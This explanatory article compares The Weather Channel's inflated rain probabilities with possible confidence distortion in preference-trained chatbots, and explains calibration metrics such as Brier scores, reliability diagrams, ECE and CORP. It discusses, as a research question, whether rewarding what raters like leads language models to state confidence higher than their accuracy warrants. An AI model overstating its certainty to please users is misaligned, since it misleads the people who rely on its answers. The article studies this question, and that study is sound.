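# Audience-pleasing miscalibration in weather forecasts and in preference-trained language models

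## What does it mean for a stated probability to be right?

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain is miscalibrated if, over many such forecasts, rain falls much more or much less often than 20% of the time. Some commercial weather services have published chances of rain that were too high, and a popular explanation is that audiences more readily forgive a forecast that made them carry an umbrella needlessly than one that left them wet. Companies train chatbots built on large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) partly on people's judgments of which answer is better. A similar pressure to please the audience might therefore distort how confident a chatbot's answers sound.

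Forecasts from The Weather Channel, an American television and internet forecaster, prompt the comparison. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 14 months of its online forecasts for 42 US locations with hourly records from nearby weather stations. The company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times. It rained on about 5.5% of those occasions, or roughly 270 times, but if the 20% had been accurate, it would have rained nearly 1,000 times.

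### One forecast and many

No single one of those 4,930 forecasts was wrong. If the day stayed dry, that was the likelier outcome all along, and if it rained, the forecast had allowed for it. Doswell and Brooks, in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, ask whether rain on a 10% forecast makes the forecast right or wrong, and answer that a single probability has no clear sense of either. (Forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% are the exception, since one contrary day refutes them.)

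A collection of forecasts can be wrong, because chance variation shrinks as forecasts accumulate. Ten forecasts of a 20% chance of rain will be followed by ten dry days about 11% of the time, even if every forecast is accurate. With 4,930 such forecasts, the share of rainy days should fall between about 18.5% and 21.5% in 99 cases out of 100. This calculation assumes the forecasts are independent, but one storm can wet several cities, so the real margin is somewhat wider. It would have to be about ten times wider to reach 5.5%. Brown (2018) notes in *Verification of ensembles* that rare events need even more data.

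Counting outcomes also requires a precisely defined event. The National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast* defines the probability of precipitation (PoP) as the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain, or the equivalent in snow, falls at any given point in the forecast area within a set period, normally 12 hours. People often read the number differently. The American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* (2008) lists four things that a 30% forecast for Boston might mean, including rain over 30% of the city and rain for 30% of the time. Only one of these, a 30% chance of rain at any given location, matches the official definition. Someone who checked the forecast against one of the other readings would mistake a difference in definition for forecast error.

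### Calibration and information

Suppose it rains in a town on 20 days out of 100. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens overall, is 20%. The morning charts look quiet on 80 of the days, and it rains on 4 of those. They look unsettled on the other 20, and it rains on 16 of those. Four forecasters work in the town.

| Forecaster | Chance given on quiet days (rain on 5%) | Chance given on unsettled days (rain on 80%) | Calibrated? | Average distance from 0% or 100% |
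| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 20% | 20% | Yes | 20 points |
| Ben | 5% | 80% | Yes | 8 points |
| Carla | 20% | 80% | No, too wet on quiet days | 20 points |
| Dan | 0% | 100% | No, too extreme on both | 0 points |

Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A set of forecasts is calibrated if p(rain | f) = f for every stated probability f. For example, it should rain on 20% of the days given a 20% chance of rain. Anna gives 20% every day and it rains on 20% of days, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her listeners could have taken the number from an almanac. Doswell and Brooks call a forecast of the base rate a "know-nothing" forecast, though they think it quite acceptable when the forecaster can't tell that day from any other.

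A chatbot that answers 70% of questions correctly and attaches "70%" to every answer would also be calibrated, but those probabilities wouldn't help users find the wrong 30%.

Anna's forecasts lack resolution, which is how far the observed frequencies differ between the groups of cases that a forecaster tells apart. Ben, Carla and Dan all separate the 5% days from the 80% days, so they have the same resolution, whatever probabilities they state. Carla's fault is much less serious than Anna's, because a listener who has kept records can read Carla's 20% as 5% and recover Ben's forecasts exactly, while no relabeling of Anna's constant 20% would reveal which days are the 80% days. Zhu and Ebert state as a general rule that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

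Sharpness is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 and 1, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster can therefore make his forecasts as sharp as he likes by ignoring his doubts, as Dan does. Brown advises preferring the sharper of two reliable forecasters (Ben over Anna) and distrusting sharpness without reliability, because it implies unrealistic confidence.

Carla's forecasts have a wet bias, meaning that she gives higher chances of rain than the observed frequencies support. The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts show roughly the same pattern. According to *Forecast verification*, a website maintained by meteorologists, Allan Murphy, a pioneer of the field, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it can be consistent with the forecaster's own best judgment, correspond to what happened, and help someone make a better decision. Carla may believe that quiet days carry a 20% risk,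 or she may think 5% and say 20%. The records of forecasts and rain would be identical in both cases, so they can't explain why she overstates the risk.

So the 5.5% figure establishes a measured error. Showing what caused it, such as a habit, a rounding rule or a piece of software, takes other evidence, and showing an intention to please viewers takes still more. Popular accounts of the weather case tend to infer the intention from the error alone.

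### How a chat model is made

Developers start with a base model, a network trained only to predict text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the tokens in real documents. This is quite like forecasting, since an outcome immediately follows each probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that base models' next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated.

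A base model continues text, which isn't the same as answering questions. Post-training is all the training that turns it into an assistant. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them, using the same kind of prediction training as before.

Then comes the audience. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Since people are too slow to judge the enormous number of answers that training requires, developers train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for them. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the usual recipe. The reward model typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score R for a prompt x and an answer y. Training minimizes the average of

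$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers score the same, σ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, σ is about 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13. Training thus pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

This formula has no term for truth. Correctness and well-judged confidence count only to the extent that raters notice and prefer them. Leng and colleagues add that existing comparison data generally lack explicit confidence scores, so the reward model gets little direct training on whether "90% sure" was warranted.

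In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. "Preference training" refers to both methods.

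Preference pairs don't have to record anyone's taste. In its DPO experiments, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used correct labels as the chosen answers and, on some tasks, random incorrect labels as the rejected ones. If a model's confidence shifts after this kind of training, the optimization method is a more likely cause than the audience's preferences.

Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass tests. A program assigns the reward, so pleasing a rater doesn't increase it. Expressing honest doubt doesn't increase it either if the program checks only the final answer. A released model has usually been through several of these stages, so it is hard to attribute its confidence to any one of them.

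### Three things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for three different quantities, and a training step could move one of them without moving the others.

Token probability is the internal number. An answer usually spans several tokens, so researchers often take the geometric mean of their probabilities. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This score measures how probable the wording is, which needn't match the probability that the answer is true. Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the two can differ widely. They took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text in front of each answer before scoring it. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The models looked mostly underconfident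 in the first setting and all looked overconfident in the second, although the answers and the share that were correct hadn't changed.

A stated percentage is a number in the text the model writes. Kim and Kang's prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. Such a number is the closest counterpart to a probability of precipitation (PoP), because it refers explicitly to an event that someone can check. However, the model generates "0.9" the way it generates any other text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the number agrees with the model's token probabilities.

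Confidence words are hedges such as "probably" and "I think," and strengtheners such as "certainly." To compare them with outcomes, a researcher first has to turn them into numbers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to score how much uncertainty the wording of each answer conveyed. The National Weather Service avoids the problem by fixing the scale in advance ("slight chance" is 20%, "likely" is 60 or 70%). Chatbots follow no such published scale.

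Chatbot users mostly see words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) observes that numerical scores depart from natural communication, and users who want a percentage generally have to ask for one. Ordinary chat doesn't show token probabilities, and even developers who pay for direct access may not get them. Microsoft's documentation lists them as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models that Microsoft hosts (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer), and developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* discuss an error message to the same effect for later models. "Verbal confidence," which includes both stated percentages and confidence words, is therefore what an audience can react to and most of what an outsider can check.

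### The question

Does rewarding what an audience likes move stated probabilities away from observed frequencies? If so, in which direction does it move them, and can an outsider detect the shift?

In both the weather case and the suspected chatbot case, the stated number is too high, but the effects on sharpness are opposite. Saying 20% where 5% is right moves the forecast away from zero and makes it sound more cautious, while saying 95% where 70% is right moves the answer toward certainty. Whether preference training pushes models toward certainty in this way is disputed. Leng and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence scores after PPO or DPO than before. Tao and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, and found the post-trained versions better calibrated on all three kinds of confidence.

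Bickel and Kim found the error in the 20% forecasts using only the published forecasts and the weather records. Similarly, an auditor can measure a chatbot's miscalibration using a large set of questions with known answers and the chatbot's stated confidence in each reply. To attribute the miscalibration to raters' preferences, the auditor would also want versions of the same model from just before and just after preference training. For closed commercial models, usually only the developer has both.

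## How do meteorologists check probability forecasts?

Meteorologists start by tallying forecasts against what happened. Suppose that over 1,000 days, the evidence supports a 5% chance of rain on 500 days, 20% on 300 and 60% on 200. The forecaster announces these chances, and rain falls at exactly these rates.

| Stated chance | Days | Rain | Dry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 475 |
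| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 205 | 795 |

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, built the whole subject on tables like this one. ("Verification" is the meteorologists' word for comparing forecasts with outcomes.) Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the joint distribution p(f, x), which is how often the forecaster stated f and the weather then did x, with x = 1 for rain and x = 0 for no rain. It factors in two ways:

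$$p(f,x) = p(x \mid f)\,p(f) = p(f \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The middle expression corresponds to the table's rows, which show how often it rained after a given forecast, such as 20%, and the one on the right to its columns, which show what the forecaster had said before the rainy days.

In such a table, a forecaster who uses 13 different probabilities fills 26 cells. Since the shares in those cells add up to 1, it takes 25 numbers to describe the record fully (Brown, 2002, *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*). Any single score leaves out most of this information, so meteorologists use several checks together.

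### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by stated probability and plots the share of rainy days in each group (vertical axis) against that probability (horizontal axis). If it rained as often as the forecaster said, the points lie on the diagonal, as all three do here. Forecasts that take many different values have to go into bins first, such as 5% to 15%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) advises placing each point at the average forecast in its bin, because the bin's midpoint would mislead if the forecasts cluster toward one end.

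Finally, meteorologists add the number of forecasts behind each point, usually as a histogram along the bottom. The histogram shows how sharp the forecasts are and which points to trust. In an example from *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), days given a 90% chance of more than 20 mm of rain got that much 80% of the time. According to the guide, that point deserves very little confidence because there were very few such forecasts.

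Many diagrams include two more lines. Bickel and Kim drew a horizontal "no resolution" line at the base rate. If a forecaster's probabilities were unrelated to the weather, it would rain at the base rate whatever the stated probability, and all the points would lie on this line. They also drew a "no skill" line halfway between the no-resolution line and the diagonal. A group of forecasts improves on the base rate if its observed frequency is closer to the stated probability than to the base rate, and the two distances are equal on the no-skill line.

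Common faults have recognizable shapes:

| Fault | Where the points lie | Example, with a base rate of 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overforecasting (a wet bias, for rain) | Below the diagonal | Says 30%, rains 15%; says 70%, rains 50% |
| Underforecasting | Above the diagonal | Says 30%, rains 45%; says 70%, rains 85% |
| Overconfidence | On a line shallower than the diagonal, crossing it near the base rate | Says 5%, rains 20%; says 90%, rains 70% |
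| Underconfidence | On a line steeper than the diagonal, crossing it near the base rate | Says 30%, rains 15%; says 60%, rains 80% |

A forecaster who is overconfident in this sense makes low forecasts that are too low and high forecasts that are too high, a pattern ECMWF describes as common. For a chatbot, the event is usually "this answer is correct," and stated confidences tend to be high, so often only the high-probability half of the pattern is visible. In that half, overconfidence and overforecasting look the same.

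### The Brier score

It is hard to rank two forecasters by looking at their diagrams. The usual score for that purpose is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome x:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - x_i)^2$$

A forecast of a 20% chance of rain scores 0.04 if the day stays dry and 0.64 if it rains, and lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and a forecaster who says 50% every day scores 0.25.

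Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and considers announcing some other number f. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the forecast f, and (f − p)² is zero only when f = p. So the forecaster expects the best score by announcing what he believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If he believes the probability is 5% but forecasts 20%, his expected score is worse by 0.15² = 0.0225.

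Some scores that look just as sensible aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance |f − x|, its expected value would be p + f(1 − 2p), which falls with f whenever p is below 50%. A forecaster would then get the lowest expected score by announcing 0% on every day with a less than even chance of rain. Accuracy, the share of days on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%, gives a forecaster no reason to lie but little reason to be precise. The forecaster in the example is right on 835 of the 1,000 days by this standard, and that count would be the same if the forecast had been 20% on all the 5% days.

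The logarithmic score is an alternative to the Brier score. For a forecast probability f of rain, the penalty is −log f if it rains and −log(1 − f) if it doesn't. Both scores are strictly proper, but they can rank forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193, where lower is better), but its logarithmic score was infinite, which happens whenever a forecaster gives probability zero to even one event that then occurs. Whether one such mistake should outweigh all the other forecasts is a value judgment.

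Proper scores encourage forecasters to state the probabilities they believe, but only if they want a good score. A forecaster who cares more about attracting a large audience may have reason to state a different probability.

### What a wet bias costs

Suppose the forecaster in the example starts announcing 20% on the 5% days and changes nothing else. The Brier score rises from 0.1198 to 0.1310. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split such a score into three parts, and *Forecast verification* gives the formula. Let r be the base rate, nₖ the number of days on which the forecaster stated fₖ, and oₖ the share of those days with rain. Then

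$$BS = \underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (o_k - r)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the weather. With a base rate of 20.5%, it is 0.205 × 0.795 = 0.1630, which is also the score of a forecaster who says 20.5% every day. Miscalibration is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal, and resolution is their average squared distance from the no-resolution line.

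| Forecasts | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest (5%, 20%, 60%) | 0.1198 | 0 | 0.0432 | 27% |
| 5% days announced as 20% | 0.1310 | 0.0070 | 0.0390 | 20% |
| The same, with 20% relabeled as 10.6% | 0.1240 | 0 | 0.0390 | 24% |
| 20.5% every day | 0.1630 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

After the change, the forecaster says 20% on 800 days, and it rains on 85 of them, or 10.6%. Miscalibration accounts for 0.8 × (0.20 − 0.10625)² = 0.0070 of the increase, and lost resolution accounts for the other 0.0042.

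A listener who kept records could correct the miscalibration by learning to read "20%" as 10.6%. But this wouldn't restore the lost resolution, because "20%" now covers both the 5% days and the true 20% days. Carla's listeners could undo her wet bias completely, because she didn't use "20%" for anything else. So the damage from an inflated forecast depends partly on whether the forecaster already used the inflated number for other days.

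Brier scores from different climates aren't comparable. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, someone who always says 1% scores 0.0099, far better than the honest forecaster above, without knowing anything about tomorrow. Meteorologists therefore report a skill score, the proportional improvement over always stating the base rate:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{BS}{BS_{\text{base rate}}} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{miscalibration}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

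The last column of the table gives this score as a percentage. *Forecast verification* cautions that the skill score is unstable for small samples and isn't itself strictly proper. Pooling places with different base rates can also inflate it. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 50% in another. A forecaster who always gives each town's base rate scores 0.17 over both towns, while always giving the pooled base rate of 30% scores 0.21. The forecaster appears to have 19% skill despite using only the two base rates. Computing the skill score separately for each town would give zero.

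Well-calibrated forecasts can have less skill than poorly calibrated ones. Brown analyzed probabilities that two experienced forecasters gave for icing on aircraft near large US cities. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead were right on average. Their forecasts for 1 to 8 hours ahead were 11 percentage points too high on average, and icing occurred after only about a quarter of the 50% forecasts. The short-range forecasts still had more skill (0.24 against 0.17), because they separated icing from safe conditions much better.

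Forecasts made further ahead can reasonably have less resolution, but they should still be calibrated. Bickel and Kim note that events given a probability of f should happen a fraction f of the time, whether the forecast is for the next hour or the next year.

### Starting from the outcome

Each column of the table shows the forecasts that preceded one kind of weather. The honest forecaster's average stated chance of rain was 42% before the 205 rainy days and 15% before the 795 dry days. Brown uses the difference between these averages, here 27 percentage points, as a simple measure of discrimination, which is how well the forecasts distinguish events from non-events.

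When the forecaster announces the 5% days as 20%, the average forecast becomes 43% before rain and 24% before dry weather, so discrimination falls to 19 points. The average before rain has risen slightly, so anyone who judged the forecaster only on rainy days would conclude that the forecasts had improved. The loss of discrimination comes entirely from the higher forecasts before dry weather.

Meteorologists also use this view to study what happens when people act on a forecast. Suppose a commuter carries an umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain is at least 20%. With honest forecasts, the commuter has it on 88% of rainy days (the hit rate) and 40% of dry days (the false alarm rate). With the inflated forecasts, both figures are 100%, because the stated chance is never below 20%. If the commuter raises the threshold to 60%, the figures are 59% and 10% under either set of forecasts. The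 relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold.

The ROC curve uses only the order of the forecasts, so halving every stated probability would leave it unchanged. It therefore can't reveal miscalibration, however severe. On a reliability diagram, a forecaster who always states the base rate looks perfectly calibrated, even though those forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler later applied the full approach to US National Weather Service rain forecasts and found them relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution and discrimination.

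### How much could be luck?

If a forecaster says f on N occasions and is right to do so, the observed frequency should fall within

$$f \pm 2.576\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}}$$

in 99 cases out of 100. The square root is the standard deviation of the observed frequency, and the middle 99% of a bell curve extends 2.576 standard deviations to each side. Bickel and Kim drew this band around the diagonal and counted any point outside it as miscalibrated.

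For the 800 inflated forecasts of 20%, the band runs from 16.4% to 23.6%, and the observed frequency of 10.6% is far below it. With only 100 such forecasts, the band would run from 9.7% to 30.3%, so 10.6% could be due to chance. It takes about 120 forecasts for a gap of this size to fall outside the band.

The formula relies on a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. Bickel and Kim left out any probability that was forecast fewer than 40 times. Their rule of thumb is that N × f(1 − f) should exceed 10, which requires 40 forecasts at 50% but about 210 at 5%. The 99% also applies to each point separately, so on a diagram with 11 points, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has roughly a 10% chance of at least one point falling outside its band.

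A bigger problem is that the formula assumes independent cases. Suppose the 800 forecasts cover eight neighboring cities on 100 days. If the cities always had the same weather, there would be only 100 separate tests, and the correct band would be the wide one, from 9.7% to 30.3%. The observed 10.6% would fall inside it and would no longer be strong evidence of miscalibration. If the correlation between the cities' outcomes were 0.5, the band would be about twice as wide as the formula gives (12.3% to 27.7%), and 10.6% would still be outside it. An analyst who ignores dependence therefore draws the band too narrow and will sometimes wrongly conclude that an accurate forecaster is miscalibrated. The analyst can instead estimate the variation by resampling whole days, which keeps each day's cities together.

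Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, replaced the formula with simulation. Roughly, the analyst assumes that every stated probability is correct and simulates an outcome for each forecast, giving a 20% forecast a one-in-five chance of rain, then recomputes the observed frequencies. Repeating this many times produces a spread of results, which gives "consistency bars" showing where the points would plausibly lie if the forecasts were reliable. The method works for any choice of bins, including bins that mix different stated probabilities.

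Very large samples create the opposite problem. Lane observes that with enough data, a test will always reject perfect calibration, because no real forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The size of the miscalibration then matters much more than its statistical significance.

### When every forecast is a different number

Public rain forecasts mostly come in steps of 10%, so each value collects hundreds of cases, but a statistical model can output 0.3172 one day and 0.3168 the next. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) works out what happens to the Brier score's decomposition when no forecast value repeats. Each group then contains a single day, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. As a result, miscalibration equals the entire Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, however good the forecaster is.

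Analysts group forecasts with similar probabilities into bins, and the choice of bins can change how well calibrated the forecasts appear. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, showed this with 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Dividing the probability scale into 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced drastically different diagrams, and only the one with 10 bins had a sharp spike. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts doesn't reliably help, because repeated values often fall on a boundary. An analyst could also try several binnings and publish the one that gave the result they wanted.

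Their solution, CORP, takes the choice away from the analyst. It assumes only that the true chance of rain never goes down as the stated chance goes up. It uses isotonic regression, the standard method for finding the never-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes. A procedure called pooling adjacent violators computes the curve. It sorts the days by stated chance and starts with each day as its own group. Wherever a group has a lower frequency of rain than the group before it, the procedure merges the two, and it continues until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next.

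| Stated chance | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome (1 = rain) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Frequency after pooling | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Here the 20% day was wet and the 30% day was dry, so they merge into a group with a frequency of 1/2. The 40% day was dry, and its frequency of 0 is below 1/2, so it joins the group and the frequency drops to 1/3. The 60% and 70% days merge in the same way. The merged groups are the bins, and two analysts with the same data will always get the same bins.

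One of the Niamey forecasts came from ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 52 runs of a weather model. Its stated chance of rain is the share of runs that produce rain. Pooling put all forecasts from 17% to 38% into one group and all those from 40% to 81% into another. It rained 12.5% of the time in the first group and 48.1% of the time in the second.

The pooled frequencies also give a decomposition of the Brier score. Miscalibration is how much the score would improve if the pooled frequencies replaced the stated chances. Discrimination, which takes the place of resolution, is how much better the pooled frequencies score than the base rate. Neither can be negative, and the same method works for any proper score. If the observed frequencies already rise with the stated chances, as in the 1,000-day example, the result matches Murphy's decomposition exactly.

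| Rain forecasts for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECMWF ensemble, uncorrected | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | −9% |
| Forecast from past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 4% |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 5% |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 16% |

Uncertainty was 0.244 for all four. The uncorrected ensemble did worse than someone who always stated the base rate, but it wasn't uninformative. Its discrimination was higher than that of the climate forecast, and its miscalibration more than used up the advantage. A single score would have hidden this. (The skill scores here are discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, propose this ratio as a general measure and extend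 CORP to quantities such as temperature.)

With only 92 days, some of these differences are probably noise. Pooling fits the curve to the same outcomes used to assess the forecasts, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would normally show some miscalibration. CORP diagrams therefore include consistency bands, which apply Bröcker and Smith's idea to the pooled curve. The bands use simulated curves to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance, so a real curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that these bands, too, assume that cases are independent or at least exchangeable.

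In simulations, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins did at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly flat and very few bins did slightly better. The theory behind CORP also implies that rounded forecasts are easier to check. Halving the error in the estimated curve takes about four times as much data if the forecaster uses a few fixed values, and about eight times as much if the values vary continuously.

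Pooling assumes that the curve never falls. If a quirk in a forecaster's software meant that rain was less likely after a 40% forecast than after a 30% one, pooling would flatten the dip and hide it. But some assumption seems unavoidable, and this one is about as mild as they get. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without any assumptions, no estimator can consistently recover the average squared calibration gap from finite data.

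Analysts can use isotonic regression to correct forecasts as well as test them, if they fit the curve to one period and apply it to forecasts from another. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) solves an open problem by proving that the miscalibration of forecasts corrected this way shrinks toward zero as the amount of data grows.

### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually report calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues. The event is typically that the model's preferred answer is correct. The researcher sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and computes

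$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and accuracy and confidence are averages over the bin. This is the average vertical distance between the points of a reliability diagram and the diagonal, weighted by how many answers each point represents. For the inflated rain forecasts it is 0.8 × |0.106 − 0.20| = 0.075, so the stated chances are off by 7.5 percentage points on average.

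ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed it for one set of confidence scores from a model called Laya under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. The lowest value came from 5 equal-width bins and the highest from 20. The 20 bins could not have given a lower value than the 5, because splitting a bin can raise ECE or leave it unchanged but never lower it. Under every rule, though, two methods of correcting the scores both reduced ECE, and the same method always did better.

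*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that wide bins hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model gives 62% confidence to 100 answers and gets 72 right, and gives 68% to another 100 and gets 58 right. Both groups are off by 10 points, but if they share a bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 65%, so the measured error is zero. Narrow bins tend to overstate error, because each holds few answers and chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as error. A perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins would typically get an ECE of about 0.03, so a reported ECE of 0.03 on a test of that size is not evidence of miscalibration.

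ECE also isn't a proper score, and more data wouldn't fix this. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a model can get an ECE of zero by ignoring the question and giving the same base-rate probabilities every time. In the rain example, honest forecasts, relabeled forecasts and 20.5% every day all have an ECE of zero, although their Brier scores are 0.1198, 0.1240 and 0.1630. A forecaster can even improve his ECE by saying less than he knows. Suppose he mistakenly believes that the 5% days carry an 8% risk. If he announces 8% on those days, his ECE is 0.015 and his Brier score is 0.1202. Switching to 20.5% every day would improve his ECE to zero but make his Brier score much worse, at 0.1630.

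*JUCAL* still treats a very high ECE as a sign of inaccurate probabilities, which seems right, because neither chance nor binning is likely to produce an ECE of 0.3 in a large sample. A low ECE means little without a proper score alongside it. Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, with about ten new ones appearing every year, so researchers haven't settled on a replacement.

ECE has another drawback for detecting an audience's influence. It takes the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. A model that assigns 90% probability to its answers and is right 70% of the time gets the same ECE as one that assigns 70% and is right 90% of the time. Distinguishing a forecaster who overstates probabilities from one who understates them requires the signed gaps, which are visible on the reliability diagram.

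## Did commercial weather services really skew their rain forecasts?

At least one commercial service, The Weather Channel, did. It greatly overstated small chances of rain in 2004–2006, and in its longer-range forecasts it avoided giving a 50% chance until at least 2010. There is decent evidence that it avoided 50% on purpose, but the overstated small chances may have begun as a side effect of its software. Some other media forecasters have erred toward dry weather, so commercial forecasters don't always overstate the chance of rain.

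### The Weather Channel in 2004–2006

Bickel and Kim started with one major city in each US state. The company didn't archive its forecasts, so they used a spreadsheet macro to copy them from its website once a day from November 2004 to January 2006. Each copy covered that day and the next nine. They later dropped eight cities because the nearest weather station was too far away, which left 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts.

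The average same-day forecast gave a 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained 18.0% of the time, so the forecasts were 5.2 percentage points too high on average. It rained after only 5.5% of the 20% forecasts, and those forecasts account for 4.1 of the 5.2 points.

The same-day error was 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 points in the rest of the year. The company forecast higher chances of rain in the warm months (26.2% on average, compared with 21.0%), although it rained slightly less often then.

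Same-day forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain were well calibrated, so the company wasn't inflating every forecast. But when it forecast a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time.

The study's design may exaggerate the same-day error. The company's forecasts covered the hours from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., but Bickel and Kim collected them at 11:30 a.m. Central time and, for the same day, counted only rain that fell after that. If the posted number still referred to the whole day, it would look too high even if it was accurate. This timing mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't affect next-day forecasts, which were still 3.4 points too high on average. The next-day forecasts of 10% and 20% were also miscalibrated, as they were for the same day.

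The forecasts for eight and nine days ahead had a different fault. Nearly 40% of them gave the chance of rain as either 0% or 60%. At nine days ahead, the observed frequency of rain was between 12% and 32% whatever the company forecast. So its 0% forecasts were too low, its 60% forecasts were much too high, and always forecasting the base rate would have produced a better Brier score.

### How software could have produced the bias

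The company's meteorologists rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, so Bickel and Kim attribute the long-range errors to the computer guidance the meteorologists started from. Their edits improved the shorter-range forecasts considerably but also introduced the bias at the low end. Bickel and Kim suggest that the editing tool may have caused that bias.

Forecasters using this tool adjusted the chance of rain indirectly, by changing a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder." An algorithm then looked for the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The highest chance of rain that counted as dry was 29%, and the tool seemed to treat all lower values as nearly equivalent.

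Suppose the computer guidance gives a 40% chance of showers, but the forecaster thinks the showers will miss the city and puts the chance at 5%. He changes the description to "partly cloudy." The software then lowers the chance only as far as a dry forecast requires, from 40% to 29%, which rounds to 30%. The published number is far too high, even though nobody chose it.

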